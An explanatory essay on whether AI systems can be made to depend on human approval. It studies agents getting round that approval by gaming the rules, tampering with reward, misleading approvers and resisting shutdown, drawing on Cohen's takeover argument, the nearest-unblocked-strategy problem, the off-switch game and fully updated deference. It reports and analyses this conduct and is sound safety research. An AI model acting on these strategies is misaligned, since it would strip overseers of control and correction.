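# Can an AI System Be Made to Depend on Human Input, and Would the Dependence Last?

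## What it means for an AI system to need human input

Engineered dependence is a design in which an AI system cannot function, or cannot take certain actions, without something that people continue to supply. This required input may be a password, a signature, an answer to a question or the electricity that runs the machine. The design is attractive for AI safety because, if the system stops whenever people withhold the input, they keep a say over what it does without first having to catch it misbehaving. The worry is that meeting the requirement takes time, effort or money, and anything good at finding easier ways to reach a result may find one that doesn't need the input. This applies to the AI system, the process that trains it and the people who pay for it.

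Simple systems that need human input are already on sale. The payments company Stripe runs a digital wallet called Link, and Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* presents a version for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as opening web pages, writing files and buying things. The agent never receives the owner's real card details. According to Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, the agent files a request with an amount, a seller and a reason. The owner approves or declines the request on a website or a phone, and Link releases a single-use payment credential only if the owner approves. The request expires if the owner doesn't answer within 30 minutes, and the agent has to ask again if the total goes up. Meta's personal agent, Muse, buys through the same wallet and, according to Stripe, asks the user to approve every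 purchase.

### Dependence and supervision

Dependence on human input differs from ordinary human supervision, though people use the phrase "human in the loop" for both. Under supervision, somebody watches the system and can step in, but the system would work just as well if nobody were watching. If everyone left, a dependent system would stop at the next point where it needed something from a person.

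*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role, and two of its five roles show the difference between an agent that needs human input and one that doesn't. An agent whose user is an *approver* runs by itself until it reaches a consequential action that needs a sign-off, or a login for which it has no credentials, and then it turns to the user. An agent whose user is an *observer* needs no human input, and the user can only read its activity logs and hit an emergency off-switch. An off-switch is worth having, but somebody has to notice the trouble and reach the switch in time. An approval gate blocks an action until a person permits it, so the action doesn't go ahead if nobody responds.

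The European Union's AI Act contains both arrangements. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, paragraph 4 covers supervision, requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it, override it and halt it with a stop button. Paragraph 5 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The software produces matches with or without this confirmation, so only the action depends on human input, and that dependence rests solely on a legal duty on whoever uses the system. The duty has an exception for police, border, migration and asylum work where the law considers a double check disproportionate. It has not yet taken effect, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this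 class of system.

The reason a system needs people also matters. A weak system needs help because it can't do the job, and that need shrinks as models improve. Engineered dependence has to persist despite those improvements. Feng and colleagues allow for this by treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action. They also propose a test that helps distinguish the two kinds of need. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without human help, then gets help in steps, approvals first and advice later, until it passes some threshold. An agent that passes without help doesn't need people to do the work. If it still stops and asks, it does so because of a rule, and the question is then what keeps that rule in place.

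### What people supply

Required inputs come in three kinds. *Authorization* is a key or an approval, and the person or body able to issue it is the key holder. Examples include the Link wallet and Operator, an early OpenAI web agent that handed control back to the user for login and payment details, as Axios reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). Such systems may be capable of continuing but lack permission, or the credential that comes with it.

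*Information* is a fact or a judgement that the system lacks. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that treats its user as a *consultant*. While researching the economic impact of generative AI, it asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The agent needs the content of the answer, so a bare yes is of little use to it. It depends on the user only while it lacks that information.

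*Material supply* covers power, chips and repair. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected ways to pull the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". Clegg's plan is closer to an off-switch than to a required input, because someone has to act to stop the system. But power stations also need crews, and data centres need people to replace failed parts, so a system that runs on them will eventually stop if people stay away. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, but a designer could deliberately make a system rely on people in this way.

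### Where the requirement sits

*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes an ad-buying agent that stops at a $25,000 purchase because its limit is $20,000. If that agent worked in a company's purchasing department, where a manager had the power to approve larger orders, what would make it wait for the manager?

The company could put the requirement in the agent's goals, giving the agent its own reason to find out what the manager thinks. It could put it in the training, by giving the agent lower scores for unapproved orders so that it learns not to place them. Or it could put it outside the agent, in software or hardware. For example, the payment system could withhold the card number until the manager says yes, whatever the agent's goals are. A company can do all of these at once, and probably should, because they have different weaknesses. A requirement in the goals or the training applies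 wherever the agent is used, but nobody can check it the way an auditor checks a payment system. An external control is much easier to check, but it covers only the actions that somebody thought to restrict.

Bostrom, as summarized in *Superintelligence 13*, similarly distinguishes motivation selection, which shapes what an AI tries to do, from capability control, which limits what it can do. His capability controls include sealing the AI off from the world, restricting its information, and giving it incentives to cooperate, perhaps with cryptographic reward tokens that it could not award to itself.

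### How a dependence fails

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to order $25,000 of office computers and needs only the manager's approval. The order could go through in three ways without the manager making a real decision.

*Erosion* means that somebody loosens the requirement, switches it off or lets it become a formality. The manager, tired of interruptions, might raise the limit to $50,000, or keep the limit and approve forty requests a day from a phone without reading them. Feng and colleagues call the latter rubber-stamping. They also raise the possibility that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could gradually talk a disengaged user into riskier approvals. Loosening can be sensible, which is partly why it is hard to stop. When Hill announced the Link wallet for agents, each purchase needed its own approval, and Stripe was already planning to let people choose when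 agents could act without one. Owners can now approve each purchase or approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent, according to Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control*.

*Spoofing* means that the system receives something that passes for the required input but doesn't reflect an informed human decision. The obvious case is forgery, where a program presses the button in the manager's place. To prevent this, Link requires a biometric check for each approval and doesn't accept a password instead. Spoofing can also happen without forgery. In Stripe's design, the agent writes a description of at least 100 characters saying what it is buying and why, which the owner reads before deciding. If the description is wrong, the owner passes the biometric check but approves something other than what the agent buys.

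An agent can also make a new purchase under an old approval. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that has agreed to renew a contract with a particular supplier. If the agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, it stays within its spending limit but goes beyond what the company approved. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming callback for outgoing payments.

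*Substitution* means that another source supplies what the human did, so the system no longer needs the human. The agent might find that the company has a credit account with the computer supplier and that nobody applied the limit to it. Or the company might use two years of the manager's decisions to train a model that predicts them, then have the model approve orders. The model's approvals may be good, but no person makes them, and the manager could resign without delaying any orders. Feng and colleagues define a user as an entity "human or AI" that makes the initial request, so in their scheme an agent's approver may be an AI rather than a person.

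### What presses on the requirement

An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores best on some measure. Three optimizers can work against a requirement for human input: the agent while it plans, the training process, and people who want speed or lower costs.

Most readers will picture a planning agent, which looks ahead for a sequence of actions that completes its task. If one step needs a manager's approval, waiting for the manager is one option among several, and the agent needs no malice to choose another. Feng and colleagues sketch an approver-level agent that asks the user for the key to an analysis tool and, if the user doesn't provide one, changes the analysis so that it doesn't need the tool. Most people would call that helpful, but it is also a small, harmless case of a planner working around a required input.

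In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train agents, the system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over all the steps. The designers build a reward process, which may include code, sensors and human ratings, instead of spelling out how to do the task. They hope that a policy that earns a high total reward also does the job.

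Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show how that hope can fail in a toy world of rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes objects around a grid, and its reward at each step is

reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

so the best policy delivers diamonds and keeps rocks out. They then place the scoring rule inside the grid, where the agent can reach it:

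reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend *d* to be +1 and *r* to be −1, but at the start the rule wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks to a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both values. This correction is a human input, but the agent can score higher without it because two other tiles flip *d* and *r* between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on them. The highest-scoring policy sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, the intended reward is 0 and the recorded reward is 2.

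*Reward tampering* is raising the recorded reward by influencing the process that produces it instead of doing the task. *Specification gaming* is meeting the letter of an objective while missing its purpose, and it can happen even when the scoring process is intact. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a boat-racing game gave points for hitting green blocks along the track, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The two categories overlap somewhat. Everitt and colleagues count an agent that feeds false observations to its own scoring function as both.

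Suppose the company trains its purchasing agent with a point for every completed order and a large deduction for any order above $20,000 with no approval on file. An agent that splits a $25,000 order into two of $12,500 is gaming the specification, because it obeys the approval rule while avoiding the approval the rule was meant to require. An agent that alters the approval record is tampering. An agent that manipulates the manager's preferences is also tampering, since, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, an objective always exists somewhere physical, on a computer or in a person's head. The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. If it stumbles on one of these tricks during training and is rewarded, training makes it more likely to repeat the trick, which is why training itself counts as an optimizer.

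People can end an AI system's dependence on human input most easily, because they can change the rule that requires it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats minimizing what users have to contribute as a typical design goal of AI, so any required input conflicts with the reason for buying the product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a human in the loop "often impractical", for instance in chat applications that make decisions quickly for millions of users, and a proposal that models ask before every consequential action would face the same difficulty. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman (2023) expected strong economic incentives to give AI more decision-making power, even to let it run companies, once it outperforms people at basically all jobs. Competition adds to these incentives,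 and *Superintelligence 13* warns that a controlled AI may lose out to an unconstrained one as soon as another developer is less careful. In shopping, at least, the change is at an early stage. Visa, which has a commercial interest in the matter, reports that the vast majority of deployments have kept a person in the loop, while more autonomous pilots are gaining momentum quickly.

### Four positions and four disputed points

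Pessimists argue that a sufficiently capable optimizer will get around any required input, because the requirement stands between it and a better score. Some researchers who disagree focus on the agent's goals, arguing that an agent that is unsure what people prefer, but can learn it from them, has a reason to keep seeking their input. Others focus on training and try to design the scoring so that tampering with approval never benefits the agent. A third group would rely on locks whose keys the agent cannot forge. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, since "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses".

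These positions differ on four questions. The first is whether trained systems pursue the signal itself, such as the reward or the recorded approval, or the task that the signal stands for. The second is whether a system can obtain approval without a person's judgement behind it, in which case even an unforgeable key may protect very little. The third is whether people will keep supplying the input once doing so takes time and money. The fourth is whether people supply anything, from a signature to a spare part, that a system could not get from another source.

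## The case that a capable optimizer will get around any required input

Pessimists about engineered dependence argue that an AI system is useful because it keeps looking for another way to a goal when the obvious one is blocked. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post that reproduces part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that solving real problems is "all about routing around obstacles". (Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let its developers correct it.) An approval that takes a day to arrive is also an obstacle. On this view, a system uses the same thinking to find a clever way to cut a company's computer bill and to find a way past the manager who has to sign for it, so developers can't easily train it to do more of the first and less of the second.

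### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky makes a more specific version of the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Suppose a system has found the plan that scores best on its own measure, and the developers add a penalty to rule that plan out. The next-best plan may well be a very similar one that the penalty misses.

The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The developers make it smarter, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and change its goal:

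new score = old score − 100 × (number of times the AI gives someone heroin)

The AI switches to cocaine, and after the developers ban the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. They ban all forced drugging by the AI, so it plans a separate machine to do the drugging, then thinks of paying people to do it, then of advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After the developers penalize that too, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It then becomes smart enough to stop anyone from editing its goal and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce opiates on their own.

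Each patch worked against the options the AI had at the time, so its good behaviour after a patch was poor evidence of what it would do with more options. The same could happen to the company with the purchasing agent. If the company requires the manager's approval for purchases above $20,000 and then forbids splitting orders, the agent could lease the computers for a monthly fee below the limit. If the company forbids leasing too, the agent could have a contractor buy the machines and bill for them as a service. Leases and contractors also have good uses, so a general ban is hard to write.

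Yudkowsky doesn't expect this of every system, and the entry gives three preconditions. The system must be a *consequentialist*, meaning it chooses actions for their consequences, or must run some other search that would rate a near-copy of the banned plan about as highly as the plan itself. It must work in a domain so rich that no one can be sure of having listed every alternative. And it must lack an exact specification of what people want in that domain.

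Board games show what changes when a precondition is missing. A designer who forbids a tic-tac-toe program to play in the centre can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same strategic purpose. Chess is too complicated for that, but winning is exactly defined, so nobody has to keep patching the program's criteria for a good position. Some required inputs are in domains nearly as small as tic-tac-toe. A payment system, for example, accepts a limited set of operations, which engineers can check one by one. But there are many more ways to get hold of office computers than to get a payment through, so an agent that can't make the payment may still get the computers.

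Arbital's evidence that this happens comes from people. When a law closes off a profitable scheme, they often replace it with one that barely complies. The entry warns that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms, but this matters less here because a firm cutting costs is one of the optimizers that can weaken a requirement for human input. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about the same problem, adds a machine example that fits the pattern, though it is only one anecdote about a game. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and when the rules changed it found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed. The commenter says this happened several times.

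An AI might learn the point of a ban from examples. *Learning patches* raises the possibility that, with enough patches to study, it could infer the ones nobody wrote, provided it doesn't simply learn to manipulate the human. Another commenter on the same post thinks the problem is exaggerated, because people who patch real chatbots know them well enough to write fairly general patches and to see when the model itself needs fixing. Arbital is more doubtful, arguing that "poisonous" is a single word to a person but covers an enormously complicated set of molecules, and that "do this, but not in some bad way" hides the same complexity. Today's language models weaken this point, since they have a good grasp of what "poisonous" means and could explain why a company has spending limits, but a model that understands a limit may still not keep to it.

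Arbital suggests that developers let the system use only the kinds of plan they have actively permitted, instead of everything except a list of forbidden ones. An approval gate built this way holds every action by default, so the lease would wait for the manager along with the purchase. This takes more of the manager's time, and an agent that can't go around the manager could still win approval by describing the purchase misleadingly.

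### An agent that secures its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* by considering how an agent learns its goal. Nobody can give their agent its goal directly, so it has to infer the goal from the rewards it receives.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always right. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number in the camera's picture. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the agent can't learn from past rewards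 which explanation is correct.

Cohen makes four assumptions about what happens next:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.** Suppose an agent gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to spend the early tries finding out what earns points.
2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** If one explanation were a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards mattered, a test would be a waste of time. If the two are comparably likely and the agent has a long future, a cheap test is worth running.
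3. **It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box explanation.** A chess program probably would have one, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a story about planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can entertain the camera explanation at little extra cost.
4. **Testing is cheap.** A clever agent with many possible actions can usually find an inexpensive experiment.

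An agent like this will run the test. It could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera and see which number it gets as its reward. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent discards the box explanation. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the agent concludes that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, "no observation can refute that".

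From here on, the agent does best by making sure that the camera always sees a high number. A small cheat wouldn't achieve this, because people would notice the paper and switch the agent off, and it would lose all its later reward. It has to be able to stop them from intervening. That brings in two more assumptions:

5. **With enough possible actions, some course of action would probably give the agent that control.** Cohen is blunt about what this means, which is taking over the world.
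6. **A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.** The contest is over resources. The agent gains from every further precaution, even one that raises its chance of permanent maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, and people would like some of that energy for growing food.

Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, that humanity would probably not survive if anyone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

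The argument applies fairly directly to human approval. Suppose the purchasing agent earns reward for approved orders. It can explain its past rewards by the manager being content with the orders or by the record containing an approval, since the two always went together in training. The manager corresponds to the box in Cohen's story, and the record to the camera. Since the box is never wrong, the problem lies in how the judgement reaches the agent, and a wiser or more careful manager wouldn't remove it.

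One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent some examples with paper in front of the camera and marking them as not counting. Cohen replies that the marking needs its own signal, such as a button. A slightly longer explanation then fits all the data, namely that reward equals what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This is much like the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the patch slightly changes the agent's beliefs instead of its plans. Cohen concedes that enough patches might make the camera explanation so complicated that the agent never considers it, and would like people to look into this.

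Cohen also doubts that other AI systems would be reliable guards. If the guards are also long-term reward maximizers, a more capable agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they have no reason to refuse.

Cohen identifies three limits to the argument. Assumption 4 fails for an agent that optimizes only its next few rewards, because an experiment would use up much of that short period. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he thinks ordinary progress is unlikely to produce one by accident. Finally, he doubts that the argument applies to an agent that people can still shut down, because visible tampering would be a poor way for it to earn long-term reward. This last limit makes the theory harder to test, because the theory predicts good behaviour from a system that people can easily switch off, and a trustworthy system would behave the same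 way.

### When a bypass pays

A small calculation shows what both arguments need. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a task is worth 100 points to the agent, a person approves it with probability 0.8, and asking costs 5 points in time and effort. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75

A bypass has its own chance of success and its own cost, and it also carries some risk that people detect it and impose a 100-point penalty:

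value of bypass = (chance of success × 100) − cost − (chance of penalty × 100)

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | 0.80 | 5 | none | 75 |
| Clumsy bypass | 0.50 | 10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Skilled bypass | 0.95 | 2 | 0.05 | 88 |

The agent's goal is the same in every row. If an upgrade turned the clumsy bypass into the skilled one, an agent that had asked for human input for years would stop asking, even though its goal had not changed.

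The skilled bypass isn't always the better choice. If the company raised the chance of detection from 5% to 18%, or the penalty from 100 points to 360, the bypass would be worth 75, the same as asking. The calculation therefore supports the claim that overseers have to get better at catching the agent, or punish it more heavily, as it gets better at bypassing. This is weaker than the claim that every requirement fails. The penalty also only works while the overseers can still impose it.

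The agent's incentive to bypass the manager also depends on how the manager behaves. If approval is certain and asking carries no penalty, asking is worth the full 100, and no bypass can beat that. If the manager is slow and the penalty for waiting rises from 5 points to 40, the value of asking drops from 75 to 40. If the manager is sure to refuse, asking is worth −5, and any bypass worth more than zero beats both asking and giving up. The incentive is therefore strongest for orders the manager would refuse or delay, which are the ones the company wanted a manager for. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about safeguards in general in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*: developers need them when an AI's goals are not quite right, which is also when the AI has a reason to look for loopholes. A trial in which reviewers approve nearly everything therefore gives little evidence of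 whether an approval gate will hold.

The calculation depends heavily on the task staying worth 100 points to the agent even after the manager says no. An agent that took the refusal as evidence that the order was a bad idea would value the task less, and would have less to gain from a bypass.

Could designers just set the values so that the agent has nothing to gain either way? The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, spent some time on a simple version of this problem. An agent follows instructions until someone presses a button, and then it should shut down cleanly. If it cares only about following instructions, it will try to keep people away from the button, since a shut-down agent follows no instructions. So the designers give it a combined score:

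score = *U*₁ (how well it follows instructions) if nobody has pressed the button

score = *U*₂ (how cleanly it shuts down) if somebody has

Now the agent prefers whichever condition is easier to score well in. If shutting down is easier, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button, and if following instructions is easier, it has a reason to stop them from pressing it. The designers can rescale the two scores so that the agent expects the same score either way, but this balance lasts only until the next setback. The agent then expects less from following instructions and has a reason to get the button pressed.

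MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that accepting correction conflicts with how planning works. They also concede that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into fields such as string theory. Their caution seems right, since a few unsuccessful workshops fall far short of proving that no solution exists.

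### Would real systems maximize anything?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments below the Arbital entry, agreeing with most of it but drawing a different conclusion. He thought a system that maximizes an explicit goal, minus a penalty for each bad behaviour someone has noticed, "looks totally doomed", so he expected reasonable people to build something else. Christiano accepts the precondition that nobody can specify exactly what people want, and for that reason rejects the precondition that a workable system will search for the maximum of an explicit goal.

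Yudkowsky thought his real disagreement with Christiano might be over *approval agents*, which choose actions a person would approve of instead of actions that lead to some outcome. As Yudkowsky understood him, Christiano would say that these agents don't maximize anything over a rich domain. Yudkowsky bet that they would turn out to do so once somebody filled in the details of the design.

Christiano seems right that a hand-written goal with a growing list of penalties is a bad way to build an agent. But developers who leave such a list out of the agent can still have one in its training. The purchasing agent's training score, for example, is a goal with an added penalty for unapproved orders. Even if the agent itself maximizes nothing, training can produce behavior that is similar to what the developers penalized but that the penalty doesn't cover.

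In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner offers another reply to Cohen's argument. He thinks people misunderstand what reward does in reinforcement learning. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits came before it. If the purchasing agent gets reward after comparing suppliers and filing a request, training makes it more inclined to do both, and it need never think about reward. An agent that had come to care about good purchases might even avoid tampering with its reward, because further training on a false signal could change what it cares about.

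An interviewer on Hear This Idea puts this view to Cohen with a comparison to dog breeding. Someone picks whichever of ten puppies is best at a task, breeds from it and repeats this. The dogs get better at the task, but none of them learns about the selection, let alone tries to influence it.

Turner is denying assumption 1, at least as Cohen uses it, because he thinks the trained agent doesn't investigate where reward comes from in order to get more. Cohen finds it hard to believe that a system could collect reward much better than any person without trying to. He returns to the unfamiliar video games, where an agent has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing, and an agent that treats a signal as evidence about its goal can interfere with it. Cohen also thinks part of the dispute is about words. "It just wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning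 at chess" describe the same agent, with an enormous bias towards the box explanation. Put this way, Turner is denying assumption 3, and the question is whether training on open-ended work produces such a bias.

The answer may depend on the training method. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. An algorithm that plans ahead by predicting its own reward aims at reward more or less by construction. Turner's argument applies to methods that adjust an agent's tendencies after the fact, where selecting systems for high reward doesn't guarantee that they seek it. The argument is weaker for language models because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning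 begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about it that are already there, as Turner has since acknowledged. Researchers can measure how often this happens in trained models.

If Turner is right, the reward channel is safer than Cohen fears, but the approval gate may not be. Even if an agent cares about good purchases and never thinks about reward, the manager is an obstacle whenever the two disagree about an order. Neither Turner nor Christiano gives much reason to worry less about the company. It does choose actions for their results, it has many ways to rearrange its purchasing, and it has no exact definition of adequate oversight, so it meets all three of Yudkowsky's preconditions even without any AI.

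## The case for an agent that wants the human's input

An agent has less to gain from bypassing its manager if it takes the manager's refusal as evidence that the order was a bad idea. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues propose an agent that would treat a refusal this way. Its only goal is to give people what they want, but it starts out unsure what that is, so it has its own reason to ask the manager.

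### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour, rather than a given reward, to infer what the person seems to want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a hidden quantity, θ (theta), that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a *prior*, a set of starting probabilities for the values θ might have, which it updates as it watches the human. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it sees its owner looking for coffee every morning, it should learn to fetch coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

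Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example they make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make only two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that took this only as a preference for staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands this to mean the human values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

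Here the human's input is information, and the robot does a worse job without it. The robot therefore has a reason to seek that input even if nobody forbids it to act alone.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a single decision to study whether such a robot would also let people stop it. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *u* to the human if it goes ahead, and every other outcome is worth 0. The robot doesn't know *u*.

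If the robot decides alone, the best it can do is act when the action looks good on average and switch itself off otherwise. If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action only when *u* is positive. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible:

value of deciding alone = max(E[*u*], 0)

value of deferring = E[max(*u*, 0)]

The second number is never smaller than the first, because the human chooses the better of *u* and 0 in each case, while the robot must make one choice for all cases.

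Suppose the purchasing agent thinks an order of computers is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, perhaps because the company may be about to close an office. Then

ordering without asking = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

asking a faultless manager = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The difference of 4 is the expected loss the manager prevents, a 40% chance of losing 10. The paper's main theorem generalizes this. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even for a very confident robot, though the gain is small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like an expensive hotel, where booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

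All of this holds only if the human's decision carries information about *u*. If the off switch were triggered at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected. Similarly, asking a manager who approves everything without reading it is worth exactly 2, the same as not asking, so even a tiny delay would make the agent prefer not to ask. A company that lets its approvals become a formality therefore weakens the check and removes the agent's incentive to seek approval.

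### When the agent stops asking

Now let the agent become 99% sure that the order is good, and let the manager decide wrongly 5% of the time.

ordering without asking = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

asking = 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 9.4

The agent still wants only what is good for the company, but it stops asking because it expects the manager to block a good order about 5% of the time and to catch a bad one less than 1% of the time. When a good order gains as much as a bad one loses, asking helps only if the manager is less likely to be wrong than the agent. At 60% confidence, the agent will ask a manager who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence that limit falls to 1%.

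Neth finds a similar limit in the hotel case, where the assistant books without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the owner's answer is misleading. The answer could be misleading because the microphone is noisy, or because the owner lies or doesn't know what they want. Developers could try to build an agent that never suspects people of misleading it, but Neth doubts that anyone would use it for serious work, because it would be hopeless at anything like the negotiation game Diplomacy.

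High stakes give the agent a reason to ask even when it is confident. If a bad order would cost the company 1,000 instead of 10, ordering without asking is worth −0.1 even at 99% confidence, while asking the same fallible manager is worth about 8.9. The agent would keep asking about possible disasters long after it had stopped asking about office computers, provided it recognized that a disaster was possible.

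Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't hide these limits. Their own example is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which they think should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × (how closely approval tracks *u*) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

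The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of the human's judgement. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Designers can't fix the balance by making the robot extremely unsure, because it would then be of little use. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose among, so it would probably be greatest for the most capable systems.

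Later work has changed the assumptions about the human without removing the trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. It also proves that, with a less rational human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

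The original theorem also assumes that the robot maximizes expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, so a sensible machine would allow for its own errors, and that an agent that cares especially about worst cases can rationally turn down free information because it might be misleading. The theorem also assumes that asking causes no loss. With a faultless manager and 99% confidence, the whole benefit of asking is 0.1, and an afternoon's delay could easily outweigh that.

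### Fully updated deference

An agent becomes confident by learning, and it can learn from more than the manager's answers, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in their conclusion. Their robot's only source of information about *u* is the human's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. When it starts on the first goal, its programmers go to press the shutdown button, so it concludes that the first goal was wrong. The other two are equally likely, and so different that no outcome does well on both. Suppose the AI would score 50 by splitting its effort between them, whichever is right. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right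 goal themselves, less skilfully than an AI would, and score 70, so at this point the AI prefers to shut down.

But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which of the two goals is right, and then pursue that goal itself for a score of 95. The numbers are made up, but according to Arbital, the options would rank in this order for a sufficiently capable AI. Because the AI can foresee that it will know more later, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

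According to Arbital, making the AI believe that watching people would teach it nothing would remove its reason to defer, because the AI only defers if it believes that people act on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. Uncertainty that no observation could settle doesn't help either, because the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed goal.

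Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) shows the danger more clearly with a sillier example. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded.) An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It does depend on people, but only to learn the colour. Once they say red, it has no further use for them.

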